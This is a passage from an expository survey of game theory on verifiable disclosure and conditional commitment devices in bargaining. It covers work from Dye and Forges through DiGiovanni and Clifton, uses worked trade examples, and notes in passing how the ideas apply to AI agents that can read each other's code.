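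Ronald Dye (1985) studied cases where others can't tell whether a player has any proof to give. Suppose half of all machine owners have a report, whatever their machine is worth, and buyers can't tell which half. Owners with a report disclose it if their machine is worth 6 or 9. An owner whose report shows 3 keeps quiet, because buyers may take him for someone without a report. Three quarters of the silent owners have no report, and their machines are worth 6 on average. The other quarter have a report showing 3, so buyers offer 5.25. An owner without a report gets this offer even if his machine is worth 9 to buyers. If he values it at 7 himself, he keeps it, and a sale that would have benefited both sides fails.

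If some sellers with cost 8 had no way to prove it, the same doubt would apply to the table above, and a buyer could no longer conclude that a silent seller has cost 0.

A third obstacle is that a proof may reveal more than its owner wants. Suppose the seller's invoice for 8 also names his supplier. If he shows it to prove his cost, the buyer could go straight to the supplier. Proof is worth only 0.5 to him on average under the even split, so a modest risk of losing future customers would keep him silent. Blacking out the supplier's name would solve the problem if the buyer could still trust the rest of the invoice.

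DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example of this kind from Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990). A firm will not reveal a secret technology that gives it an advantage over its competitors, so its other private information stays hidden too, and the outcome is inefficient. DiGiovanni and Clifton think AI agents could face the same problem if their source code or neural networks cannot be split into modules.

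Silence can also be the safer choice for someone who does not know what the audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a model in which firms with extreme information stay silent while those with middling information disclose it. It cites evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not display them. Under simple unraveling, the best would be expected to disclose first.

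### Proof and commitment in the laboratory

All of this assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, so senders disclosed less than the theory predicts. The paper's own experiment varied whether senders could lie and how far they could commit to a disclosure plan.

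A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's actual colour. The sender's message could be "red", "blue" or empty. Under the verifiable rule, senders could leave the message empty but could not name the wrong colour. Under the unverifiable rule, they could send any of the three messages.

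In each round, the sender publicly chose a plan that set the probability of each message for each colour of ball. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The message came from the public plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revised plan. The higher this probability, the more the sender was committed to the public plan. Each of the 384 participants played 25 rounds of a single treatment, mostly with a new stranger each round, and the analysis uses the last ten rounds.

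Without commitment, the theory of unraveling applies under the verifiable rule. A sender who sees a red ball shows it, so an empty message means blue. If senders can lie, they always claim red, and the receiver learns nothing.

In theory, full commitment leads to the same outcome whether or not the sender can lie. A sender who can lie should announce a plan to say "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. "Red" is then true half the time, which is just enough for a rational receiver to guess red. The sender wins two rounds in three instead of one in three. A sender who can't lie can do the same by committing to send an empty message for every red ball and half the blue ones. Commitment should therefore make messages more informative when the sender can lie and less informative when the sender can't.

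Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make from the sender's messages. A value of 1 means this receiver is always right, and a value of 0 means the messages are useless.

| Chance that the public plan applies | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed |
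|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

With little commitment, the results were close to the theory's predictions. Senders who could not lie revealed nearly everything, and the messages of those who could lie conveyed no useful information. More commitment changed informativeness in the predicted direction under both rules. But under the verifiable rule it fell only from 0.90 to 0.77, about a quarter of the predicted drop, and with full commitment provable messages were still far more informative than unproved ones.

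Fréchette and colleagues propose "commitment blindness" as the explanation, meaning that some senders choose their public plan as if they could not commit at all. Such a sender promises to show every red ball and misses the chance to profit from hiding it. Other senders did use that chance. In the 80 per cent treatment with verifiable messages, the public plans had an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the plans that senders revised after seeing the ball. Agents that are better than these students at exploiting commitment might therefore disclose less if they can commit only to their own messages.

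The receiver in this game could not use proof against the sender, and a sender who proved that the ball was red could expect $2. The high figures under the verifiable rule therefore support the reasoning about silence, but they do not show that a buyer would disclose her value to a seller who can still set the price.

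## 2004 to 2013: conditional commitments without disclosure

A buyer can safely prove her value only if something already binds the seller's price. Between 2004 and 2013, game theorists worked out which outcomes players can reach by making their commitments conditional on each other's when no one can prove their private information.

"I will if you will" is hard to make precise. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting, so the promises do not determine what they do. If one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give a commercial example. Two retailers each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price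 by $50, so each price would have to be $50 below the other.

In 1971 Nigel Howard tried to escape this circle with an infinite hierarchy of reactions, in which each level responds to the rules of the level below. The hierarchy was too complex to find many uses. Tennenholtz's 2004 programs avoid the circle more simply, because each program responds to the other's text, which is fixed before either program runs. Kalai and colleagues kept this idea but replaced the programs with abstract objects.

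### Responding to a device instead of an action

A *commitment device* is an object that a player submits and that fixes their action as a function of the other players' devices. With two players, every pair of devices d₁ and d₂ must determine exactly one pair of actions:

R(d₁, d₂) = (player 1's action, player 2's action).

A retailer may promise to meet a competitor's posted price, because that price is printed in the competitor's advertisement. The newspaper would have to reject a promise about the price the competitor ends up charging, since that price may depend on the promise itself.

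Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, and the lawyers know each other's type. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards tough ones. If the spouses' payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium. A flexible lawyer's behaviour depends on whom the other spouse has hired, not on what that lawyer will do, much as the copy-matching program's action depends only on the other program's text.

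The spouses can also choose not to use lawyers. Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices *voluntary* if each player can choose any action unconditionally, and the other player's device can detect that they did so but not which action they chose.

Their theorem says that every finite two-player game has a single voluntary set of devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that gives each at least what they could secure against the other's harshest punishment. The pair must also be one the players could produce by choosing their actions jointly, at random if necessary. Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*, after a similar one about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

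The proof must handle games in which the players need to randomize together. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If instead each fights independently with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p², which is at most 3⅛. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that the players can get by randomizing independently, because his programs randomize separately.

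Kalai and colleagues use a device with three parts: the name of a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. Here the plan is to let a fair draw decide who fights, and the fallback is to fight. If both devices name the same plan, they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. With 0.7 and 0.6 the result is 0.3, which is below ½, so player 1 fights. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other picks, so neither can bias the draw. If the devices name different plans, each plays its fallback. A player who deviates therefore gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5.

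In some games the harshest punishment is random, and it fails if the opponent can see in advance which action the punisher will take. Kalai and colleagues therefore exclude devices that react to the other device's fallback. Each device responds to the plan that the other names, but not to everything inside the other device.

The players also have to name the same plan, which can be difficult because many plans could be equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of standard contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect ordinary conversation to solve the problem in most cases.

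### When each player has a secret

In these games the players know each other's payoffs. Kalai and colleagues add one example with private information, in which the choice of a device works as a message. A treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places. Each of two players lives in one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there. They can dig it up only if they both go to the right place, and they cannot talk. Without devices, they can succeed at most two times in three.

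Now each player has a stubborn device and a flexible one. The stubborn device goes to its owner's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is flexible. If each player submits the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, the players always find it.

Neither player has a reason to mislead the other here, because both want to meet at the treasure. But a seller with cost 0 would gladly pass for one with cost 8 if choosing a different device made that possible. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) shows how this incentive limits the payoffs available to players who learn their types before submitting their devices. She proves that the payoffs they can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually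 rational. As in the earlier theorem, a single set of devices is enough to reach all these payoffs.

Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, state the three conditions for players whose types are independent and whose payoffs don't depend on the other players' types. The first condition is that the payoffs are feasible, meaning that they result from some plan that assigns a probability distribution over joint actions to every combination of types. The other two are the ones defined for the mediator at the start: no type gains by claiming to be another, and every type gets at least what it could secure against a punishment chosen without knowing that type.

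For two players, both directions of the theorem follow from ideas already described.

**Every such payoff is attainable.** Take a plan that meets the three conditions, and add a fourth part to the device of Kalai and colleagues, a claimed type. If both devices name the same plan, they look up the two claims in it and carry out the actions it prescribes, with the two numbers again supplying any random draw. If they name different plans, each plays its fallback action. Suppose one player names the plan, claims their true type, and draws their fallback from the harshest punishment of the other. The other player can then deviate in two ways:

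- They can name the same plan but claim a false type. Incentive compatibility means that this does not pay.
- They can name another plan or refuse to commit. They then face the punishment, which does not depend on their type, and interim individual rationality means that this does not pay either.

Only feasible and interim individually rational payoffs are attainable. In any equilibrium of any voluntary set of devices, the outcomes for each pair of types form a plan, so the payoffs are feasible. They are also interim individually rational, because a player of type t could refuse to commit and choose any action. The other devices' response to a refusal cannot depend on the type of the player who refused, so the equilibrium must give type t at least what it could get against that response.

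Type t could also submit the device that type s submits in equilibrium. The other devices would respond as they do to type s, so type t would get the outcome meant for s. In equilibrium this cannot be profitable, which is the condition for incentive compatibility. The condition arises because any type can submit any device. A device can respond to a claimed type, or to a device that only one type is supposed to use, but it cannot verify the type of the player who submitted it. DiGiovanni and Clifton likewise attribute the condition to the inability of Forges's players to disclose their private information.

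### What commitment adds in the trade example

The best rule for a buyer who values the good at 10 or 2 and a seller whose cost is 0 or 8 needed a mediator. Under this rule, the price is 5 when the value is 10 and the cost is 0, 8 when the value is 10 and the cost is 8, and 2 when the value is 2 and the cost is 0. Each of the last two deals fails one time in six. Commitment devices can replace the mediator. Each trader submits a device that names this rule, and enters a value or cost and a random number between 0 and 1. When one of the two smaller deals is possible, the devices add the random numbers and drop any whole number from the sum, and the deal goes through if the result is below 5/6. Suppose the value is 10, the cost is 8, and the random numbers are 0.7 and 0.45. They add up to 1.15, which leaves 0.15, so the deal goes through at a price of 8. With random numbers of 0.5 and 0.4,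 the result would be 0.9 and the deal would fail.

The traders gain 10/3 on average, and Forges's theorem implies that no other device of this kind can do better. The buyer's agent can read every line of the seller's program and still not know his cost, even if sellers with different costs are meant to write different programs, because the seller with cost 0 can submit the program written for cost 8. Reading each other's code lets the traders commit to a binding rule without a middleman, and they gain much more than the 2 they get when both exaggerate at halfway prices. But it does not change the rents needed to induce honesty.

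Only 1/6 of a unit is missing here, but the same limit can be far more severe. The imitation argument works for any number of types, and also when one player's secret affects the other's payoff. Conditional commitments therefore cannot produce any trade in the used-car example, where no incentive-compatible and voluntary procedure can.

Kalai and colleagues point out that the timing of the commitment also matters. Before learning their own figures, the two traders could bind themselves to the flatter prices of 5, 7.5 and 2.5. A seller who already knows that his cost is 8 would refuse those prices. An owner who sends out a bargaining program before knowing what the deal is worth might therefore reach the full 3.5, provided the program stays bound after the owner learns its value.

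### Contracts that everyone can read

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2009) object to choosing a set of commitment devices to suit the result. If players may only commit to a fixed action or sign a "reciprocal contract", the theorist has practically assumed that they will cooperate. Peters and Szentes instead choose a formal language that includes arithmetic and allow every contract that players can define in it.

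The language gives every finite text its own number, known as its Gödel code. A contract is a function from the code numbers of the other contracts to a set of permitted actions. To write the reciprocal contract, a player needs a text that refers to its own number, but inserting a number into a text changes the text and hence its number. The solution is to start with a text that has a blank:

*Cooperate if the other contract's number is that of the text obtained by taking text number __ and writing its own number in its blank; otherwise, defect.*

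Let k be the number of this incomplete text. The contract is finished by writing k in the blank, so it refers to the text obtained by writing k in the blank of text k, which is the finished contract itself. Two players who submit it both cooperate. Any other contract has a different number, so it defects against a player who submits one.

Peters and Szentes also see a problem in programs that reward only exact matches. A program that cooperates only with its own copy defects against one that computes the same thing but has different text, and they argue that no program can fully avoid this problem. A contract in their language can require that the other contract describe the same function, however it is worded. (Later work looks for programs that respond to behaviour in a less demanding way.) The contracts that support their own equilibria nevertheless respond to exact code numbers. The wording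 even serves as a signal, since two types of a player can submit contracts that do the same thing but have different code numbers because one includes a harmless true statement such as "k + 1 > k".

In this way a player's choice of contract can reveal their type. The other players' contracts list the number that each type is supposed to submit and prescribe an action for each. The choice still doesn't prove the player's type, since a player can submit another type's contract, so the plan must again be incentive compatible. But a player who reveals their type reveals it to everyone, including anyone who has not agreed to the plan.

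This is a drawback because a contract may leave several actions open until its owner has read the other contracts. Peters and Szentes give an example with two equally likely types, t₁ and t₂, in which only one player knows the type. The informed player chooses between a₁ and a₂, and the uninformed player chooses between b₁ and b₂. The table lists the informed player's payoff first.

| | b₁ if type t₁ | b₂ if type t₁ | b₁ if type t₂ | b₂ if type t₂ |
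|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| a₂ | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would like to play a₁ and b₁ when the type is t₁, and a₂ and b₂ when it is t₂, so that each always gets 3. A mediator could arrange this. The informed player would have no reason to lie to the mediator about the type, since they would get 2 instead of 3.

With public contracts the plan fails. Suppose the uninformed player submits a contract that leaves both of her actions open. The informed player's contract shows her that the type is, say, t₁. It can punish her for deviating, but both of its options leave her an attractive reply: she gets 4 from b₂ if he plays a₁, and 4 from b₁ if he plays a₂. He can only keep her guessing by choosing at random. If he plays a₁ with probability π, her two actions give her

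4 − π from b₁ and 5π − 1 from b₂.

The better of the two is smallest at π = 5/6, where both equal 19/6, or about 3.17. This is still more than the 3 she would have got under the plan, so she deviates whatever the value of π.

The same threat would work if she did not know the type. The informed player could punish her by playing a₂ when the type is t₁ and a₁ when it is t₂. Each of her actions would then bring her 4 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. Forges's theorem therefore allows the plan that public contracts rule out. The four-part device hides the claimed type and the fallback from the other device, while a public contract that differs by type reveals the type to the deviator before the punishment begins. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the weakness of public contracts as unconditional disclosure that leaves the punishing player open to exploitation.

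To prove that a plan is out of reach, Peters and Szentes have to rule out every possible threat, including contracts that tailor the punishment to the exact wording of the deviation. They show that this tailoring doesn't help. For any set of contracts the others might submit, there is one fixed punishment that the deviator can bring about while keeping whatever options he wants. If there were no such punishment, he could write a contract that uses its own code number to compute how the others will respond to it, and then permits exactly the actions that were supposed to be incompatible with that response, which is a contradiction.

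The published version, Peters and Szentes (2012), concludes that contracts like these generally support fewer outcomes than a central mediator could. The loss disappears if types are independent and each player cares only about their own type, because the punished player then learns nothing useful from the punisher's type. Forges and Salomon note that under a similar assumption, the set that Peters and Szentes find matches the one in Forges's theorem. The trade example has this structure, because if either side refuses to trade, the other gets nothing. Revealing types through contracts therefore adds no obstacle there, but it does not remove the limit of 10/3.

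### When players can still walk away

In Forges's model, players remain bound by their commitments after they learn something about each other. Forges and Salomon show how much this matters by comparing her theorem with an infinitely repeated, undiscounted game between the same players. In the repeated game, players can reveal their types at the start, but each can still abandon the plan afterwards.

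One of their examples, from Koren (1992), involves two people who prefer different activities. A sociable player gets 3 if both do that player's favourite activity, 1 if both do the other's favourite, and 0 if they do different activities. A stubborn player gets 3 from the favourite activity and 1 from the other, with or without company. Under the proposed plan, two sociable players toss a coin, a sociable player gives way to a stubborn one, and two stubborn players each do their own favourite.

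Let p be the probability that the other player is sociable. A sociable player expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from honesty. Claiming to be stubborn yields 3 against a sociable counterpart and nothing against a stubborn one, an average of 3p. With binding commitments, honesty is therefore best as long as p is at most ½. In the repeated game, a liar who turns out to face a stubborn counterpart can drop the pretence and still secure ¾, so lying yields an average of 3p + ¾(1 − p), and honesty is best only if p is at most ⅕. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games*, an earlier paper by Forges, finds that a repeated game of this general kind may have no equilibrium, whereas the set of payoffs in her commitment theorem is never empty.

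Forges later studied a single negotiation in which the players commit only at the end. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016), the players first talk without a mediator and then consider a contract that either can reject in light of what they have heard. There may be no decision that both would accept, even if only one player has a secret and the other does not care what that player does. Forges gives conditions under which agreement is still possible.

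The best rule for the trade example would be vulnerable if the traders could renegotiate after exchanging their claims. Both would agree to restore the smaller deals that the rule cancels. But if they always did so at the rule's prices, a buyer with value 10 would again gain by claiming a value of 2.

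## 2022: disclosure on condition of a matching commitment

A buyer who values an item at 10 gains by claiming to value it at 2 only if nobody can check the claim. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore added proof to the conditional commitments that Forges had studied. In their model, a device determines how its owner acts and which other players see proof of the owner's type.

A commitment to disclose if the other player does is circular in the same way as "I will if you will". If each of two devices disclosed exactly when the other did, both could disclose or both could stay silent, and nothing would determine which. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this circularity as Kalai and colleagues did, by making each device respond to which device the other player has submitted, not to what that device does.

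### One device with two functions

Every device contains two functions, and both take the other players' devices as input. The *disclosure function* returns yes or no for each other player. If player i's function returns yes for player j, j sees proof of i's exact type; otherwise, j learns nothing new. The *response function* returns the owner's action, and it can also use a public random signal and any types the other players have disclosed to the owner.

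The game then runs in this order:

1. Each player learns their own type.
2. All players submit their devices at the same moment.
3. The disclosure functions determine who sees whose type.
4. The random signal arrives, and the response functions determine everyone's actions.

Nobody makes a decision after the second step. A buyer cannot reconsider the price after seeing the seller's proof, because her device has already fixed what she will pay for each cost he might prove.

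To support a target outcome x(t), the players use devices d₁, d₂ and so on that work as follows. Player i's device

- discloses i's type to player j if j has submitted dⱼ, and discloses nothing to j otherwise;
- plays i's part of x(t) if every other player j has submitted dⱼ, and otherwise plays i's part of a punishment.

If exactly one player has submitted something else, the other players' devices punish that player as harshly as they can. If several have, the devices may do anything, because equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by switching alone.

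Every type of a player submits the same device, which looks up the type as an input, just as a seller's program can look up a cost stored outside its text. A seller with cost 0 and a seller with cost 8 both submit d₁, so a buyer who reads d₁ still considers the two costs equally likely. Players therefore reveal nothing by choosing a device, and the disclosure function controls what they reveal afterwards. In the contracts of Peters and Szentes, by contrast, different types may submit different texts and so reveal themselves to everyone.

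### Why nobody gains by switching

These devices form an equilibrium whenever the target outcome is interim individually rational (DiGiovanni and Clifton, Theorem 1). A device cannot act on another player's type unless that type is disclosed to it. If everyone submits the agreed devices, all players disclose their types to one another, so each device has the information it needs to carry out its part of x(t). If player j submits something else, the others still disclose to one another, so they can coordinate a punishment that depends on their own types. They don't know j's type, but the definition of interim individual rationality requires a single punishment that works against every type of j.

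Now suppose that player j has type t and switches to another device, which leads to some action a′. The others respond with the punishment τ, so j's expected payoff is

E[uⱼ(a′, τ) | t] ≤ maxₐ E[uⱼ(a, τ) | t] ≤ Uⱼ(t | t).

The first inequality holds because no action does better than the best one. The second is the condition that the target outcome is interim individually rational. Player j therefore does at least as well by staying with dⱼ, whatever the new device would have disclosed or done, and the proof is complete.

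This argument does not use incentive compatibility. Forges's model needed it because a player could submit the agreed device and enter a false type. Here the agreed device has no input for a claimed type, and submitting it discloses the player's true type. A player who wants to avoid disclosure must submit a different device, which triggers the punishment. The inequality Uⱼ(t | t) ≥ Uⱼ(s | t) may fail, meaning that type t would prefer the treatment meant for type s, but no available device lets type t obtain it.

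### Why the punisher stays hidden

The devices withhold the punishers' types from the player they punish because information would help that player escape. Someone who knows the punishers' types can choose the best action for each case, while someone who doesn't must choose one action for all of them:

E[maxₐ uⱼ(a, τ) | t] ≥ maxₐ E[uⱼ(a, τ) | t].

The left side is a deviator's payoff if it learns the others' types before acting, and the right side is its payoff if it does not. Interim individual rationality only guarantees that the payoff from the target outcome is at least as large as the right side.

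In the example that Peters and Szentes used against public contracts, the plan gives the uninformed player 3. Public contracts reveal the other player's type to her, so she would get about 3.17 by deviating, even under the harshest punishment. With conditional disclosure, she learns the type only if she has submitted the agreed device. Deviating would then cut her payoff from 3 to 1.5, so the plan becomes an equilibrium.

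With more than two players, the disclosure function must distinguish between them. Suppose two suppliers want to punish a shop that has not submitted the agreed device, and they would do the most damage if the supplier with the lower cost opened a shop next door. The suppliers need to see each other's costs to know which of them should open it. But if the shop also learned this, it could prepare for the right rival. Since the devices determine disclosure separately for each pair of players, the suppliers can share their costs with each other without revealing them to the shop.

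### All 3.5 in the trade example

The buyer worth 10 or 2 and the seller with cost 0 or 8 can now use the halfway prices that failed with a mediator who had to take their word. Each submits this device:

*If the other device is the same as this one, prove my figure, and trade at the midpoint whenever the value exceeds the cost. Otherwise, prove nothing and refuse to trade.*

The prices are again 5, 9 and 1, and each trader has the following average gains:

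| Trader | With the agreed device | If they could pass for the other type | With any other device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 10 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Buyer, value 2 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |
| Seller, cost 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Seller, cost 8 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |

The buyer with value 10 would still rather pass for the buyer with value 2, but she can hide her value only by submitting a different device, and then the seller's device does not trade. Every worthwhile sale takes place, and the traders' combined gain averages the full 3.5. Without proof, they could gain at most 10/3 on average with binding devices.

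Voluntary proof also reached 3.5, as long as the traders could count on an even split once the figures were known. The device does not need that assumption, because it fixes the price rule before anyone proves anything. The buyer with value 2 can therefore show her value to a seller who would otherwise have used it to charge her 2.

The gain of 1/6 looks small because private information caused only a mild problem in that example. When costs and values are both uniform between 0 and 1, the same device raises the traders' average joint gain from 9/64 to 1/6 of a unit, the full value of efficient trade, and no sponsor has to contribute anything. This does not contradict the 1983 theorem, which assumes that traders cannot prove their figures. In the used-car example, no trade was possible, even if the car was worth 1.5 times the seller's value s to the buyer. If the seller's device proves s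 to a buyer whose device is committed to pay 1.25s, every car is sold. Each side gains a quarter of s, and the average joint gain rises from 0 to 0.25.

### Which payoffs are within reach

DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every equilibrium of the game with devices has payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. The argument is the same as for Forges's theorem, but without incentive compatibility. It again requires that players be free not to commit, an option the paper introduces in a footnote. A player who refuses to commit reveals neither its type nor its action to the other devices, so in equilibrium every type must get at least what it could secure against a punishment chosen without knowing either.

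Without the option, the other devices could punish a player more harshly than the definition allows. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the first gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. If the second player cannot see the first player's choice, the harshest punishment is to toss a coin, which leaves the first player with ½ on average. A device that could read the choice in the first player's device would always choose the opposite and leave that player with 0.

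Together the two results imply that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. This set contains every payoff in Forges's theorem, which also requires incentive compatibility. The results also imply that devices limited to full disclosure or none can achieve every payoff that partial disclosure, such as proving only that one's value is above 5, would allow.

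The players can attain any efficient payoff in equilibrium if it is also interim individually rational. DiGiovanni and Clifton omit this second condition when they conclude that "any efficient payoff can be attained in equilibrium". Under the flatter prices of 5, 7.5 and 2.5, for example, every worthwhile sale takes place, so the plan is ex post efficient. But a seller with cost 8 expects a loss from it, so by the converse no set of devices can make the plan an equilibrium.

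At least one such payoff exists in any game with finitely many types and actions, or more generally whenever the game without devices has an equilibrium and an efficient improvement on it is available for each combination of types. In an equilibrium where nobody discloses anything, each type is already playing its best reply to the others' strategies, so if the others used those strategies as a punishment, the most it could get is its equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium is therefore interim individually rational. For each combination of types, we can then replace the equilibrium outcome with the one that has the highest total payoff among those that leave nobody worse off. The result is ex post efficient, because any change that helped one player without hurting another would give a higher total, and none is available. It is also still interim individually rational, because nobody loses in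 any combination and so no type's average payoff falls.

For example, the traders might start from halfway pricing on their word alone, in the equilibrium where both strong types exaggerate with probability 0.6:

| Value and cost | Each trader's average gain when both exaggerate | Replacement | Each trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.2 | certain sale at 5 | 5 |
| 10 and 8 | 0.4 | certain sale at 9 | 1 |
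| 2 and 0 | 0.4 | certain sale at 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 8 | 0 | no sale | 0 |

The replacement plan is the halfway plan with true figures. It could not be a remedy in Forges's model, because the improvement gives the strong types a reason to lie. Conditional disclosure makes every improvement of this kind available.

The comparison must be between outcomes for the same types. DiGiovanni and Clifton's formal definition of efficiency instead compares what a player could get for one combination of types with what that player expects on average. Read literally, it would exclude even the halfway plan, because a sale at 5 gives both strong traders 5, more than the 3 each expected. This does not affect the theorem, because its proof does not use efficiency.

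### Many equilibria, and disputes over which is fair

The theorem establishes which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, but does not imply that players will reach a good one. If both traders submit a device that discloses nothing and refuses every deal, they gain 0 instead of 3.5, and neither can do better by switching alone. They could also settle on the fixed price of 5, which requires no disclosure and brings them 2.5.

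In the trade example, one argument against the equilibrium without trade is that a trader risks nothing by submitting the halfway device, even when expecting a refusal. If the other device matches, the trader makes no loss whatever the two figures are, and if it doesn't, the halfway device keeps the trader's figure hidden and refuses to trade. But the same argument applies to a device with any other prices between cost and value, so it doesn't help a trader choose the prices.

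Those prices can differ widely. The seller's side gets the whole 3.5 if the traders always trade at the buyer's value, and the buyer's side gets it if they always trade at the seller's cost. Both plans are efficient equilibria. The two sides can disagree even if neither is greedy. The buyer may think an even split is fair, while the seller may have spent 2 on advertising the object and think it fair to recover that amount before splitting the rest. For a value of 10 and a cost of 0, the buyer's device then names a price of 5 and the seller's a price of 6. The devices don't match, so a deal worth 10 fails even though both traders would have preferred either price to no deal.

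DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this. They cite work by Julian Stastny and colleagues on disagreements between agents with different ideas of fairness, and write that agents will need to coordinate on target outcomes or be flexible in choosing among them. Flexible devices might each have a list of acceptable plans and use the first plan on the seller's list that is also on the buyer's. The deal here would then go through if both traders listed both plans. But a buyer who expects the seller to list both has a reason to list only her favourite, so the traders would still be bargaining, over plans instead of prices.

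The traders could also discuss plans before they submit anything, but the choice of plan may then reveal what the devices were meant to hide. Suppose a seller is asked to choose between the halfway plan and the fixed price of 5. He prefers the halfway plan whether his cost is 8 (he gets 0.5 instead of nothing) or 0 (he gets 3 instead of 2.5), so his choice reveals nothing. But if the fixed price were 7, and only the buyer with value 10 would accept it, the seller with cost 0 would get 3.5 from it and choose it, while the seller with cost 8 would still choose the halfway plan. The buyer would then know the seller's cost before the seller had proved anything. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the players somehow already share a plan.

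### When nobody can enforce the punishment

The devices bind their owners to punish as well as to cooperate. In the trade example, punishing means refusing a deal that would benefit both traders, though a trader whose offer of a halfway plan was refused may well prefer to haggle. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study a weaker kind of commitment, in which players are bound only if all their contracts agree. Otherwise the contracts are void, and each player does whatever seems best at that point.

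Whether the halfway plan survives then depends on how the haggling would go. If both strong types exaggerated with probability 0.6, a buyer with value 10 could expect 1.8 from haggling and a buyer with value 2 could expect 0.2. Both get more from the plan. But in one of the equilibria Myerson describes, only the buyer exaggerates, and a buyer with value 10 gets 4.5. A buyer who expected this would turn down the halfway plan and hold out for lower prices.

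Secrecy is not always best for the punisher here either. Celik and Peters give an example with two firms that produce the same good. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 48 or 56, firm 2 has a unit cost of 52 or 80, and the price is 80 minus their combined output. If each cost is equally likely and the firms compete without an agreement, their formulas give firm 1 an expected profit of 196 when its cost is 48. If firm 2 has revealed its cost beforehand, firm 1 earns 256 if that cost is 80 and about 128 if it is 52, an average of about 192. Firm 1 does worse on average because firm 2 produces 9⅓ units instead of 8 when its low cost is known. Firm 2 can therefore make walking away from an agreement less attractive to firm 1 by revealing its cost.

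This could not happen in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, because a punishing device is committed to its response and information can only help the player being punished. Once punishers act in their own interest, information also changes what they do. Celik and Peters find that players who reveal part of their information through the contracts they offer can sometimes reach outcomes unavailable to a mediator who cannot enforce punishments.

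### Shared beliefs, shared chance and identical devices

The model assumes that all players share a common prior, and DiGiovanni and Clifton do not relax this assumption. How much it matters depends on the plan. Under the halfway plan, no trader loses with any pair of figures, so every type is willing to take part whatever it believes about the other side. Under other plans, a trader's beliefs can affect whether she takes part. Suppose the buyer with value 10 is to pay 11 if the cost is 0 and 8 if it is 8. She loses 1 in the first case and gains 2 in the second, so she gains 0.5 on average if the two costs are equally likely. If she thinks that a cost of 0 has a probability of 0.8, she expects to lose 0.4 and refuses. A seller who wrongly assumes that she shares his beliefs will offer a plan that she never accepts.

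The random signal is the only part of the model that resembles a trusted third party. Players need it if the target outcome involves a joint lottery, as when two of them must draw lots for something they cannot divide, but the halfway plan does not require it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say the players could all use the same natural source of randomness instead of a third party.

Random punishments require more care than random targets. In the game of heads and tails, the second player punishes the first by tossing a coin. If the toss comes from the public signal, the first player's device can read it and match it every time, so the first player gets 1 instead of ½. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the punishment is independent of the deviator's action, so the punishers must draw it from a source that the deviator cannot read. Several punishers could share such a draw among themselves, along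 with their types.

The requirement of an exact match is harder to accept. Like the copy-matching program, the device punishes any other device, including one that would have disclosed the same type and taken the same action. This might not matter much for two copies of one company's agent, but it could prevent most deals between agents from different developers.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's answer is a program that checks what the other programs do instead of which programs they are, though this leaves a small chance that a deviator escapes punishment. They expect this to reduce the need for developers to coordinate but not to remove it. If an agent's commitments are implicit in the parameters of a neural network, another agent that was trained independently may be unable to tell whether they meet its conditions, and so cannot safely disclose anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*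 (2025) similarly objects that the whole approach may be impractical, because agents may be unable to reveal their strategies or source code in practice and their implementations may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the model as an upper limit on what bargainers could achieve without a mediator. In their view, neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and commitment power it requires.

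## 2022: three games in which unconditional disclosure falls short

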